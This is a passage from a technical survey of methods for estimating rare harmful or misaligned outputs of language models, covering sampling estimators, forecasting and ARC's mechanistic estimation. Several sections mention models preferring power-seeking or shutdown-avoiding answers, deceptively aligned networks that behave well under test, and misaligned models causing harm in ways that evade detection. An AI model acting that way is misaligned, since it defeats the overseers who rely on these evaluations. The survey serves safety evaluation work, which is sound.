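| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
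| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

The choice made little difference on the other two distributions, strings of Python tokens and of English words. But the same model, target and samples can give a reasonable estimate or a useless one, depending on an assumption about the tails. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t form by its performance on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive Monte Carlo can measure. A tester could do the same, but would have to assume that the choice still works for much rarer events.

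The fit is also cruder than the word "fit" suggests, because the published pseudocode gives every coordinate the same distribution, with centre 0, scale 1 and five degrees of freedom. By the usual definition of scale, this distribution has variance 5/3, whereas the whitened coordinates have variance 1. A typical vector drawn from the fitted distribution is therefore about 29% longer than a typical whitened activation.

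Treating the coordinates as independent is the same kind of assumption that Parulekar and Liu criticise in quadratic logit decomposition. Whitened coordinates can still tend to be extreme on the same inputs. Parulekar and Liu tried a joint Student-t distribution, in which one shared random factor scales all the coordinates together. On the hexadecimal codes, this reduced the number of severe underestimates from one of 12 targets (8%) to none, which is only weak evidence that the joint version is better.

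The diagnostics suggest that slow random walks did not cause the underestimates. Even in runs whose estimates were far too low, the acceptance rate was close to the intended one. In the runs examined, the margins became nearly uncorrelated with their earlier values within about 9 to 13 steps, and each round had 900 steps. These checks don't rule out every sampling problem, because they would not detect a separate region of winning activations that the walks never entered.

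Repeating a run doesn't expose the errors either, because the runs can agree closely on an estimate that is wrong by orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. In each combination of model and distribution, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 26%. The errors varied much more from target to target, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.1 on the same scale, where 3.1 is a factor of more than a thousand. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance.

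### Noise in the reference values

A target with p = 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear about 4.3 times in the benchmark's 2³² samples, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%. The error is 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. The reference values for the rarest targets are probably a little too high on average, because a target whose count was low by chance was less likely to enter the benchmark.

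This noise is too small to explain the losses. At α = 1.5, an estimator that knew the exact probabilities would lose only about 0.1 on average against references based on five hits. It could still affect close comparisons, so Parulekar and Liu repeated the scoring without the targets that had come up fewer than 20 or fewer than 50 times. They also split the symmetric losses by the number of hits:

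| Hits in 2³² samples | Quadratic logit decomposition, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | Quadratic logit decomposition, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 | 108 | 18 | 95 | 19 |
| 20 to 50 | 76 | 17 | 72 | 16 |
| 50 to 200 | 51 | 21 | 45 | 12 |
| 200 to 2,000 | 36 | 28 | 33 | 20 |
| Over 2,000 | 15 | 89 | 10 | 31 |

GA-AMLS does better on all but the most common targets. This includes targets with 50 to 200 hits, whose references are accurate to 14% or better, so noisy references don't explain its advantage on rare events. Much of that advantage comes from quadratic logit decomposition getting worse as targets get rarer. The loss of 108 in the first row is what estimates about 3,000 times too high would produce.

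In the last row, where the references are accurate to about 2%, GA-AMLS loses on both models. A few dozen estimates close to zero would be enough to produce its score of 89 on the two-layer model. If we keep only targets with at least 50 hits and pool the distributions, GA-AMLS averages about 51 on that model, compared with 31 for quadratic logit decomposition. On the one-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition is ahead in every row, though the scores in the last row are close, at 13.3 and 14.4.

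After these checks, Parulekar and Liu dropped their claim that GA-AMLS is better throughout under symmetric penalties, and now claim only that it does better on the rarest events. The narrower claim seems well supported for these models, and the method is meant for rare events. It is unknown whether the claim holds for models with more than four layers or for natural prompts.

An activation that produces the target output may also not correspond to any text, in which case the estimate counts failures that can't happen. Fitting the distribution to activations from real inputs reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by applying the same level-by-level approach to actual prompts and responses.

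## 2025 and 2026: rare behaviour in generated text

GA-AMLS and the estimators before it measure how often a language model's next token is one particular token. A harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long, and many differently worded answers may be equally harmful. A judge has to read and label each answer, and when there are thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model. Most work on generated answers estimates elicitation probabilities, so the query stays fixed and only the answer is random.

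### Agents and milestones

The first attempts concerned agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a command line. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate how often an agent completes a task it almost always fails.

The milestone method divides the task into stages. The tester starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, counts how often it completes that stage, and multiplies the success rates to estimate p, the probability of completing the whole task. This is level-by-level splitting with hand-chosen levels. Suppose a task has two stages and the agent passes each of them 10% of the time, so p is 1%. A hundred complete runs estimate p with a relative error of 99%, while a hundred runs of each stage reduce the error to 43%.

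Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5. They ran the agent 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone. At first they counted a full run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order. Under this rule, the milestone estimates were good, and the measured success rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for only one task.

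Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would care only about the final result. When Højmark and colleagues graded the runs that way, the success rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimates were mostly too low. Four of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it, change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
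| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The bias arises because an agent can often finish a task by skipping a milestone or reaching milestones in another order, and the product of the milestone rates leaves out those successes. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural sequence, so the bias is probably worse for tasks such as debugging a large program. For the first task in the table, the estimate is thirty times too low, though that comparison rests on three successes in a hundred runs. Every other task had a success rate of at least 25%, so the results tell us little about how well the method works at 10⁻⁶.

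In the other method, expert best-of-N, the agent writes several possible continuations at each step, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is the i-th on the list, the step contributes a factor of 1/(i(i+1)), and the estimate is the product of these factors over all steps.

This formula wrongly counts even the top continuation as only a half. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, so its score is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, the same as the expert estimate in the table, yet the agent nearly always completes it. Højmark and colleagues point out that no later correction can repair this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task can lower its score to that of a task that really is hard.

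If the agent fails every run at every milestone, the tester can only put an upper bound on its success rate. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a record guarantees when an agent can try many times, in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. In one example, the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If its success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, the chance of forty failures in a row would be 2.5%, so 8.8% is the upper bound at 97.5% confidence. At that rate, the agent would pass all four milestones in one unbroken run about once in 17,000 tries.

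What this means for a long campaign depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Count each try at one milestone as one attempt:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, 169 attempts leave 166 places where an unbroken run of four successes could end. The chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 1%.
- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign. The same record then keeps the chance below 1% for no more than 10 attempts.

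Both bounds assume that an agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why a cap on the average chance would not be enough. Suppose the agent completes every milestone in 1% of campaigns and none in the rest. Two milestones tested separately would each have a success rate of 1%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.01% for completing both, but the true rate is 1%.

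### Forecasting the worst query in a larger set

Chatbots raise a different problem of scale, because a developer can test perhaps a thousand queries before release and then receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tried to predict the riskiest query in a large set from a small one. They start by measuring each test query's elicitation probability p, even if it is tiny, and turning it into a score,

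ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. It is −2.91 for p = 10⁻⁸, −2.63 for 10⁻⁶ and 0.37 for one half.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, supplies the next step. For many distributions, the largest values follow a pattern called the Gumbel law, under which the share S(ψ) of queries that score above ψ shrinks exponentially once ψ is high enough:

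ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Pick the ten test queries with the highest scores.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of each one's rank (as a share of the test set) against its score. This gives a and b.
3. For a set of n queries, find the score that a share 1/n should exceed, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Convert that score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

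Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁸, and the queries ranked between them fall on a straight line. Then a is about −8.0 and b is about −27.9. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.5, so the forecast score is −(11.5 − 27.9)/(−8.0) = −2.05, and p is e^(−7.77), or 4.2 × 10⁻⁴. The riskiest query in the larger set should be about 420 times as risky as the riskiest one tested.

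A small change at the top of the list can change the forecast considerably. If the line had ended at 3 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶, the forecast would have been about 2.3 × 10⁻³, or 5.5 times as high. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten queries makes the forecast sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test set. They also have no proof that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel law, but argue for it by analogy with the way a language model's errors shrink as its training grows.

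For each of 19 chemical and biological topics, the main tests measured how likely a model was to output one fixed sentence of harmful information. One forward pass gives the exact probability of a given sentence, however small. The researchers had another model write 100,000 queries per topic, and tested two versions of Claude and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the sentence's highest probability across 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

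The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of 50. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was a factor of 16 to 29, depending on the size of the larger set. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Its answer was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

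They also forecast two other quantities. The first is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. In this test, the event was the model producing a single revealing word, given the beginning of the sentence. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven, while forecasts from a normal distribution were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The second quantity is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. This can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. For example, 100,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ each have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure in total.

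Testing for a fixed sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 for some topics, and checked whether they contained a keyword. The forecasts of the worst query were much closer in this experiment, with an average error of 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. But it could not measure tiny probabilities, because the lowest non-zero rate measurable with 100 samples is one in 100.

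Sampling also biases the forecast, which uses only the top of the list. Suppose all 1,000 queries have an elicitation probability of exactly 1%. With 100 answers to each, three or four queries will produce five or more failures by luck, so they will seem at least five times as risky as they are.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to misaligned actions. They used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and multiple-choice questions on topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average absolute error in the probability was 0.05. On the questions a developer would need to forecast, where no tested prompt had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

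"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" says that a forecast for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from a thousand queries to a billion means extending the fitted line over a factor of a million, and the paper tested it over a factor of a thousand at most. The forecast also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, but real attackers change their queries in response to what the model does.

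### Tilted distributions

Extreme-value forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring each one by repeated sampling is slow. The other recent methods try to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed theirs from statistical physics. They take a score φ(x) of the whole completion x and define a tilted distribution,

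p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)/Z(λ),

where p(x) is the model's ordinary probability of x. A negative λ makes high-scoring completions more common, and λ = 0 gives back the ordinary model. The constant Z(λ), the average of e^(−λφ) over ordinary completions, makes the probabilities add up to one.

Dorman and colleagues cannot sample from p_λ directly, so they use a form of Metropolis–Hastings called transition path sampling. Each step cuts the current completion at some token, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. If the new ending comes from the model itself and has the same length as the old one, the model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving e^(−λ(φ(new) − φ(old))). When λ = −1, the sampler accepts every ending that raises the score φ and about 14% of those that lower it by 2.

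A strongly tilted walk rarely visits ordinary text, so it can't show on its own how common the rare text is. Dorman and colleagues therefore run walks at several values of λ and pool the samples, giving each completion the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_j α_j e^(−λ_jφ(x))/Z(λ_j),

where α_j is the share of the samples that come from the walk with λ_j. The unknown Zs are themselves averages that the pooled samples can estimate, which gives one equation for each Z, and a computer solves them together. Suppose half the samples come from λ = 0 and half from λ = −1, with Z(−1) = 50. A completion with a score of 12 then gets a weight of about 1/1,600. No completion can get a weight above 2, because half of the samples come from the ordinary model.

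Dorman and colleagues experimented on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They chose a small model so that they could draw millions of samples. One event they studied was a story that is very hard to read by a standard readability formula. The others were completions to which the model gives an unusually high or low probability. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling their data.

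The main doubt is whether the walk moves freely enough. A late cut changes little of the text, while an early cut discards most of what made the completion unusual, so the walk will often reject the new completion. As with splitting, the score must also show partial progress, so a judge's yes or no is not enough. If the real score takes too much computation, Dorman and colleagues suggest guiding the walk with one that takes less, as long as the two are correlated.

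### Reweighting answers from an unsafe variant

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, worked on safety failures in larger models. They began by asking five openly available models the same 313 harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks. They sampled 10,000 answers to each question, and also took the single answer the model gives at temperature zero. The figures are shares of the questions:

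| Model | Harmful answer at temperature zero | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure these probabilities with fewer samples. Their sampling distribution Q is a copy of the model with its internal activations shifted so that it gives harmful answers more often. The tester samples answers from the copy, has the judge label them, and reweights the harmful ones in the usual way.

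Long answers easily get extreme weights, so Angell and colleagues keep Q close to the original model in two ways. They can use the altered copy to generate only the first few tokens and the original model to generate the rest, so only those first tokens affect the weight. They can also blend the original model's probabilities into the copy's at every token. With an equal blend, each token can at most double the weight, so after ten tokens it is at most 1,024.

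The cross-entropy method, run on a tenth of the questions, sets the strength of the alteration, the point of the switch and the proportions of the blend. The same settings are used for the rest of the questions. In the paper's tests, a stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but made Q less like the original model, and the settings found by the cross-entropy method gave the smallest errors.

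For most questions, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Two milder failures, telling users what they want to hear and inventing facts, were also tested with 20 questions each. The method did at least as well as naive Monte Carlo on both at every sample size. Its advantage was larger when the failure was rarer.

The comparison leaves out every question for which the 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure. Based on the table above, that excludes about 82% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B and 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, and these are the questions where failures are rarest. The selection also inflates the lowest reference values. A question with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 answers. If it does, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, ten times too high. Even a reference value of 10⁻³ is based on only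 ten failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

Some of the estimates are far too low for this comparison to confirm. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the riskiest rewording, which is 300 million times higher. They conclude that small changes in wording can shift the risk by several orders of magnitude.

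That conclusion is probably right, because ordinary sampling confirmed the high estimates for the riskiest rewordings. The size of the gap is less certain. If the altered copy's failures are worded differently from the original's, 1,000 draws can miss the original's most likely failures, making the estimate far too low. This error would be expected in an estimate as small as 5 × 10⁻¹².

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the risk from unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that a set of n queries contains one above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one query in a thousand exceeds τ, a set of 500 has a 39% chance of containing one. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the other 70% well. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the unseen set was little more than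 twice as large as the known one, and because a random split puts rewordings of the same question on both sides.

### Moving the budget between partial answers

Højmark and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that testers of agents should look at weighted ensemble sampling, a method from molecular physics. Liu and colleagues have now adapted it to answers from a language model. It needs no altered copy, because every token comes from the original model. The only thing that changes is how many times the tester continues each partial answer:

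1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend all of them to the next checkpoint, say twenty tokens further on.
3. Sort the partial answers into bins, according to a signal of how likely they are to end in a failure.
4. Decide how many answers each bin should have, for instance the same number in every bin, and fill the places by drawing from the answers already in the bin, in proportion to their weights.
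5. Share the bin's total weight equally among its new answers, and return to step 2.
6. When the answers are complete, add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose N is 100 and, at the first checkpoint, 98 partial answers look harmless and 2 look risky. With equal bins, the method continues 50 of each kind. Each harmless one carries a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each risky one 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the risky ones fail and none of the others do, p̂ is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Continuing only the original two risky answers would probably have produced no failures.

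Adaptive multi-level splitting discards everything below its current level, but here each occupied bin keeps at least one answer and all of the bin's weight. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any N and any choice of bins, so a poor signal doesn't shift the average estimate, though it can make a single estimate unreliable. In the example, the 50 promising answers all descend from two beginnings, so they won't include any type of failure that starts differently.

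A poor signal can make the method worse than naive Monte Carlo. Suppose that, in the same two bins, one promising answer in ten ends in failure, compared with one harmless-looking answer in 10,000. Liu and colleagues' formula for large N then gives a variance about 4.5 times lower than with naive sampling. If one harmless-looking answer in 100 fails instead, most failures come from the neglected bin, and the variance is about 1.6 times higher than with naive sampling.

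Liu and colleagues use as the signal either a score of the partial answer or the model's internal representations, which earlier research had found to contain early signs of whether an answer will be safe. They report that the method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling on several safety tasks, with both small and large models. The tester can also change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same samples without introducing bias, whereas an altered copy built to produce one kind of harm may hardly ever produce another.

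### From one query to a deployment

The four methods answer different questions, and their authors checked them in different ways:

| Work | What it estimates | Check | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The risk from a large set of queries | Elicitation probabilities in the larger set | The ten riskiest test queries already follow the Gumbel law |
| Dorman and colleagues | How often completions of one prompt have an extreme score | Direct sampling, for the less extreme scores | The random walk reaches all kinds of rare completion |
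| Angell and colleagues | The elicitation probability of one query | 10,000 ordinary answers per query | The altered copy fails in the same ways as the original |
| Liu and colleagues | The elicitation probability of one query | A proof of unbiasedness, and experiments | The signal separates promising beginnings from harmless ones |

A forecast for a deployment depends on what people ask as well as how often the model fails on each query. Dorman and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both propose measuring a sample of queries with one of the last three methods, then extrapolating with the first. This would also combine the methods' errors. A sampler that misses failures makes some queries seem safer than they are, and if those queries belong among the ten riskiest, the fitted line will be wrong.

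Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could also use their method after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would remove some of the guesswork about future queries, since the data would come from real use. Developers would still have to measure this probability for many queries.

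### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to some query once in a million times. The judge recognises every harmful answer, but it also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. The share of answers it flags is

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴,

about a hundred times the true rate. Only one flagged answer in 101 is really harmful. If the developer made the model perfectly safe, the measured rate would fall by just 1%.

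A better sampler doesn't help with this. The judge gives an answer the same label whichever distribution it came from, so an unbiased estimator still converges on the rate at which the judge flags answers, 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. A sampler guided by the judge's score will also mostly draw answers that the judge flags by mistake, since these make up 99% of flagged answers.

Subtracting the false-positive rate is hardly practical either. To estimate a true rate of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, the tester would have to know the false-positive rate to within 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of its value. That takes about a million false positives, and therefore around ten billion harmless answers with reliable labels.

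The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the table of harmful answers above. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000 has an 18% chance of flagging at least one in 10,000. If it made mistakes at that rate on every question, it would produce Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% even if none of the answers were harmful. An error rate of about one in 7,400 would do the same for Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. Angell and colleagues used a judge fine-tuned from a model with about two billion parameters. They name the judge as a possible source of error, but their discussion of limitations does not give its error rate.

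Two of the studies largely avoid false positives because they measure simpler events. Jones and colleagues check whether a fixed sentence appears, and Dorman and colleagues use a formula to score readability. However, checking for a fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same information, and an unreadable children's story is not a safety failure.

A tester who needs a real judge can have people review the answers it flags. In the example above, reviewing 10,000 flagged answers would uncover about 100 harmful ones, enough to correct the estimate to within about 10%. Collecting that many flags with naive Monte Carlo would take 100 million answers, so the faster samplers would be useful here, provided each reviewer's finding gets the same weight as the answer reviewed.

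Reviewing flagged answers does not find the harmful answers that the judge misses. If the judge misses a fifth of them at random, the estimate is only 20% too low, which hardly matters at this scale. But the misses may not be random. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that evade detection, and an estimate would then leave out that kind of failure entirely.

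## 2025 and 2026: estimating from the weights instead of samples

While others worked on generated text, the Alignment Research Center kept looking for a way to estimate the probability of a failure from a network's weights. Its 2024 method, quadratic logit decomposition, had performed worse than importance sampling, and the center had no agreed standard for how good such an estimator should be. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the standard that an estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

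The post gives an example of how knowing a network's structure can help. Suppose a catastrophe detector reacts only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 × 10⁶ in total.

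With these numbers of samples, each event should occur only about once, so neither gives a precise estimate. With a million samples per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs, which makes the estimated product zero. Using a hundred times as many samples, or 3 × 10⁸ in total, would reduce the error to about 17%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples for the same error.

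As in Xu's example with 20 directions, multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. So the estimator needs an explanation of the network's structure. ARC does not expect people to understand this explanation. It may be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC stated this hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ, together with any catastrophe detector, and let x be a random string of bits. The goal is to estimate the average output, E[M_θ(x)]. Naive Monte Carlo runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and has an expected squared error of ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].

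In the first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π that is at most a constant times as long as θ. For every ε above zero, G must then meet three conditions:

1. It runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which means at most a constant times as long as the sampling would take.
2. Its squared error is no larger than sampling's: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)].
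3. It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that the estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the inputs are n bits long, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Naive Monte Carlo would return 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator may return 1 only when it has that explanation.

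The rule makes sense if the network may be deceptively aligned, because good behaviour in a hundred tests is then weak evidence about its behaviour on other inputs. For ordinary networks, the rule seems perverse. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) extends it to every part of a network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator is not allowed to treat them as correlated in general.

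The same post uses an example from number theory to show that following the rule need not reduce accuracy. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Averaging 10,000 randomly chosen scores estimates the overall average with an error of about 0.01. A mechanistic estimator can start by guessing that the scores average zero and are unrelated. Checking 10,000 of them then moves its estimate by at most 10,000/2³⁰, or about 10⁻⁵. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is around 2⁻¹⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the mechanistic estimate is about 300 times closer. But nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated, and if they are related, the estimate could be terrible.

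ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator can always match sampling because a large departure from the default guess must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%. Several gates may reuse the same bits, in which case π can describe the correlation. Or only the first 10 bits may matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1 by chance. The 49% then has no further explanation, so π states only that those 10 bits matter, and the estimator runs all 1,024 combinations.

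If the estimator has time to check only 512 of the inputs, it can count the 1s among those and assume that half of the others give a 1. By my arithmetic, its squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. The gain is small because the remaining outputs are unpredictable, which is why the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

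The first version of the principle is flawed because π can contain the answer. The average output is a single number, so it easily fits into the explanation, and G can copy it out without analyzing the network.

To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator receives a random c and has to estimate the average over x for that c, and its error only has to match sampling on average over contexts:

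E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For example, the context c could be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different answers, too many to list in an explanation roughly the same size as the weights. The explanation has to contain information about the network that helps with most contexts.

An explanation is also useful only if it can be found, so in another version, which ARC calls "train and explain", an algorithm E builds the explanation while the network is training. E sees all the random choices made in training, and its running time can be at most a constant multiple of the training time. If E took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

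### Why matching sampling is not enough for rare events

The principle has a gap that matters a great deal for low-probability estimation. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and failures have probability p. The variance is then p(1−p), so an estimator with the budget for N samples may have a squared error of up to p(1−p)/N. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p². It therefore passes the test whenever

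p² ≤ p(1−p)/N, which means N ≤ (1−p)/p, or roughly N < 1/p.

With p = 10⁻⁹ and a budget of a million runs, the permitted error is √(10⁻⁹/10⁶), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than thirty times p. An estimator could return zero, p itself or thirty times p and still count as matching sampling.

The random context does not close this gap. If p is below about 1/N for every context, an estimate of zero passes for each one and therefore on average. Matching sampling is a weak requirement here because sampling is useless when failures are this rare. Proving the whole principle would therefore not by itself provide a useful estimate of a rare failure. For that, ARC would also need to do much better than sampling on structured networks, as it hopes to.

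### Cumulant propagation through a small network

ARC's most developed mechanistic estimator is cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution, starting with the means (first order) and the variances and covariances (second order). The third cumulant of a single variable is the average of (X − mean)³, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. All of a Gaussian's cumulants beyond the second order are zero, so the higher ones describe how a distribution differs from a Gaussian.

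The method carries estimates of these numbers through the network one layer at a time. If it tracks only means and covariances, it works like this:

1. Start with the input distribution. For standard Gaussian inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. At a layer of weights W, replace the means μ by Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ by WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a layer of ReLUs, treat each unit's input as Gaussian and calculate the mean and variance of its output from a formula.
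4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of units by the probability that the first is active and the probability that the second is active.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each layer, and return the mean of the output.

At no point does the algorithm run an input through the network.

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the first layer computes

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂.

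Each has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Two ReLUs turn them into a₁ and a₂, and the last layer adds these together to give y. This version also tracks third cumulants:

| | z₁ and z₂ (each) | a₁ and a₂ (each) | y = a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.399 | 0.798 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.341 | 0.682 |
| Third cumulant | 0 | 0.326 | 0.653 |

The last column is twice the one before it because a₁ and a₂ are independent. The mean of 0.798 is exactly right.

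Now suppose that a failure means y is above some threshold s. Let σ be the standard deviation of y, κ₃ its third cumulant, and t the number of standard deviations between the mean and s. The estimate is

Pr[y > s] ≈ Q(t) + (κ₃/6σ³) × (t² − 1) × φ(t),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, and φ(t) is the height of its bell curve at t. The second term corrects for lopsidedness. For two thresholds, the results are:

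| | y above 3 | y above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and variance | 0.38% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Estimate with third cumulant | 1.73% | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| True probability | 1.80% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

At a threshold of 3, adding the third cumulant almost corrects the estimate. At a threshold of 6, it raises the estimate by a factor of 50, but the result is still about 1,500 times too low. Each further cumulant extends the range of thresholds over which the estimate is reasonable, but the estimate is still badly wrong beyond that range.

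The approximation in step 4 depends on the covariances being small. If two ReLU inputs have variance 1 and covariance 0.6, step 4 gives their outputs a covariance of 0.15, while the true value is 0.18. In a wide network with random weights, covariances between different units are typically around 1/√n, where n is the number of units per layer. For n = 256, that is 1/16, and the largest term that step 4 leaves out is about 2% of the one it keeps. Each unit's input in such a network is also a sum over so many units that it is nearly Gaussian.

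### The result for wide random networks

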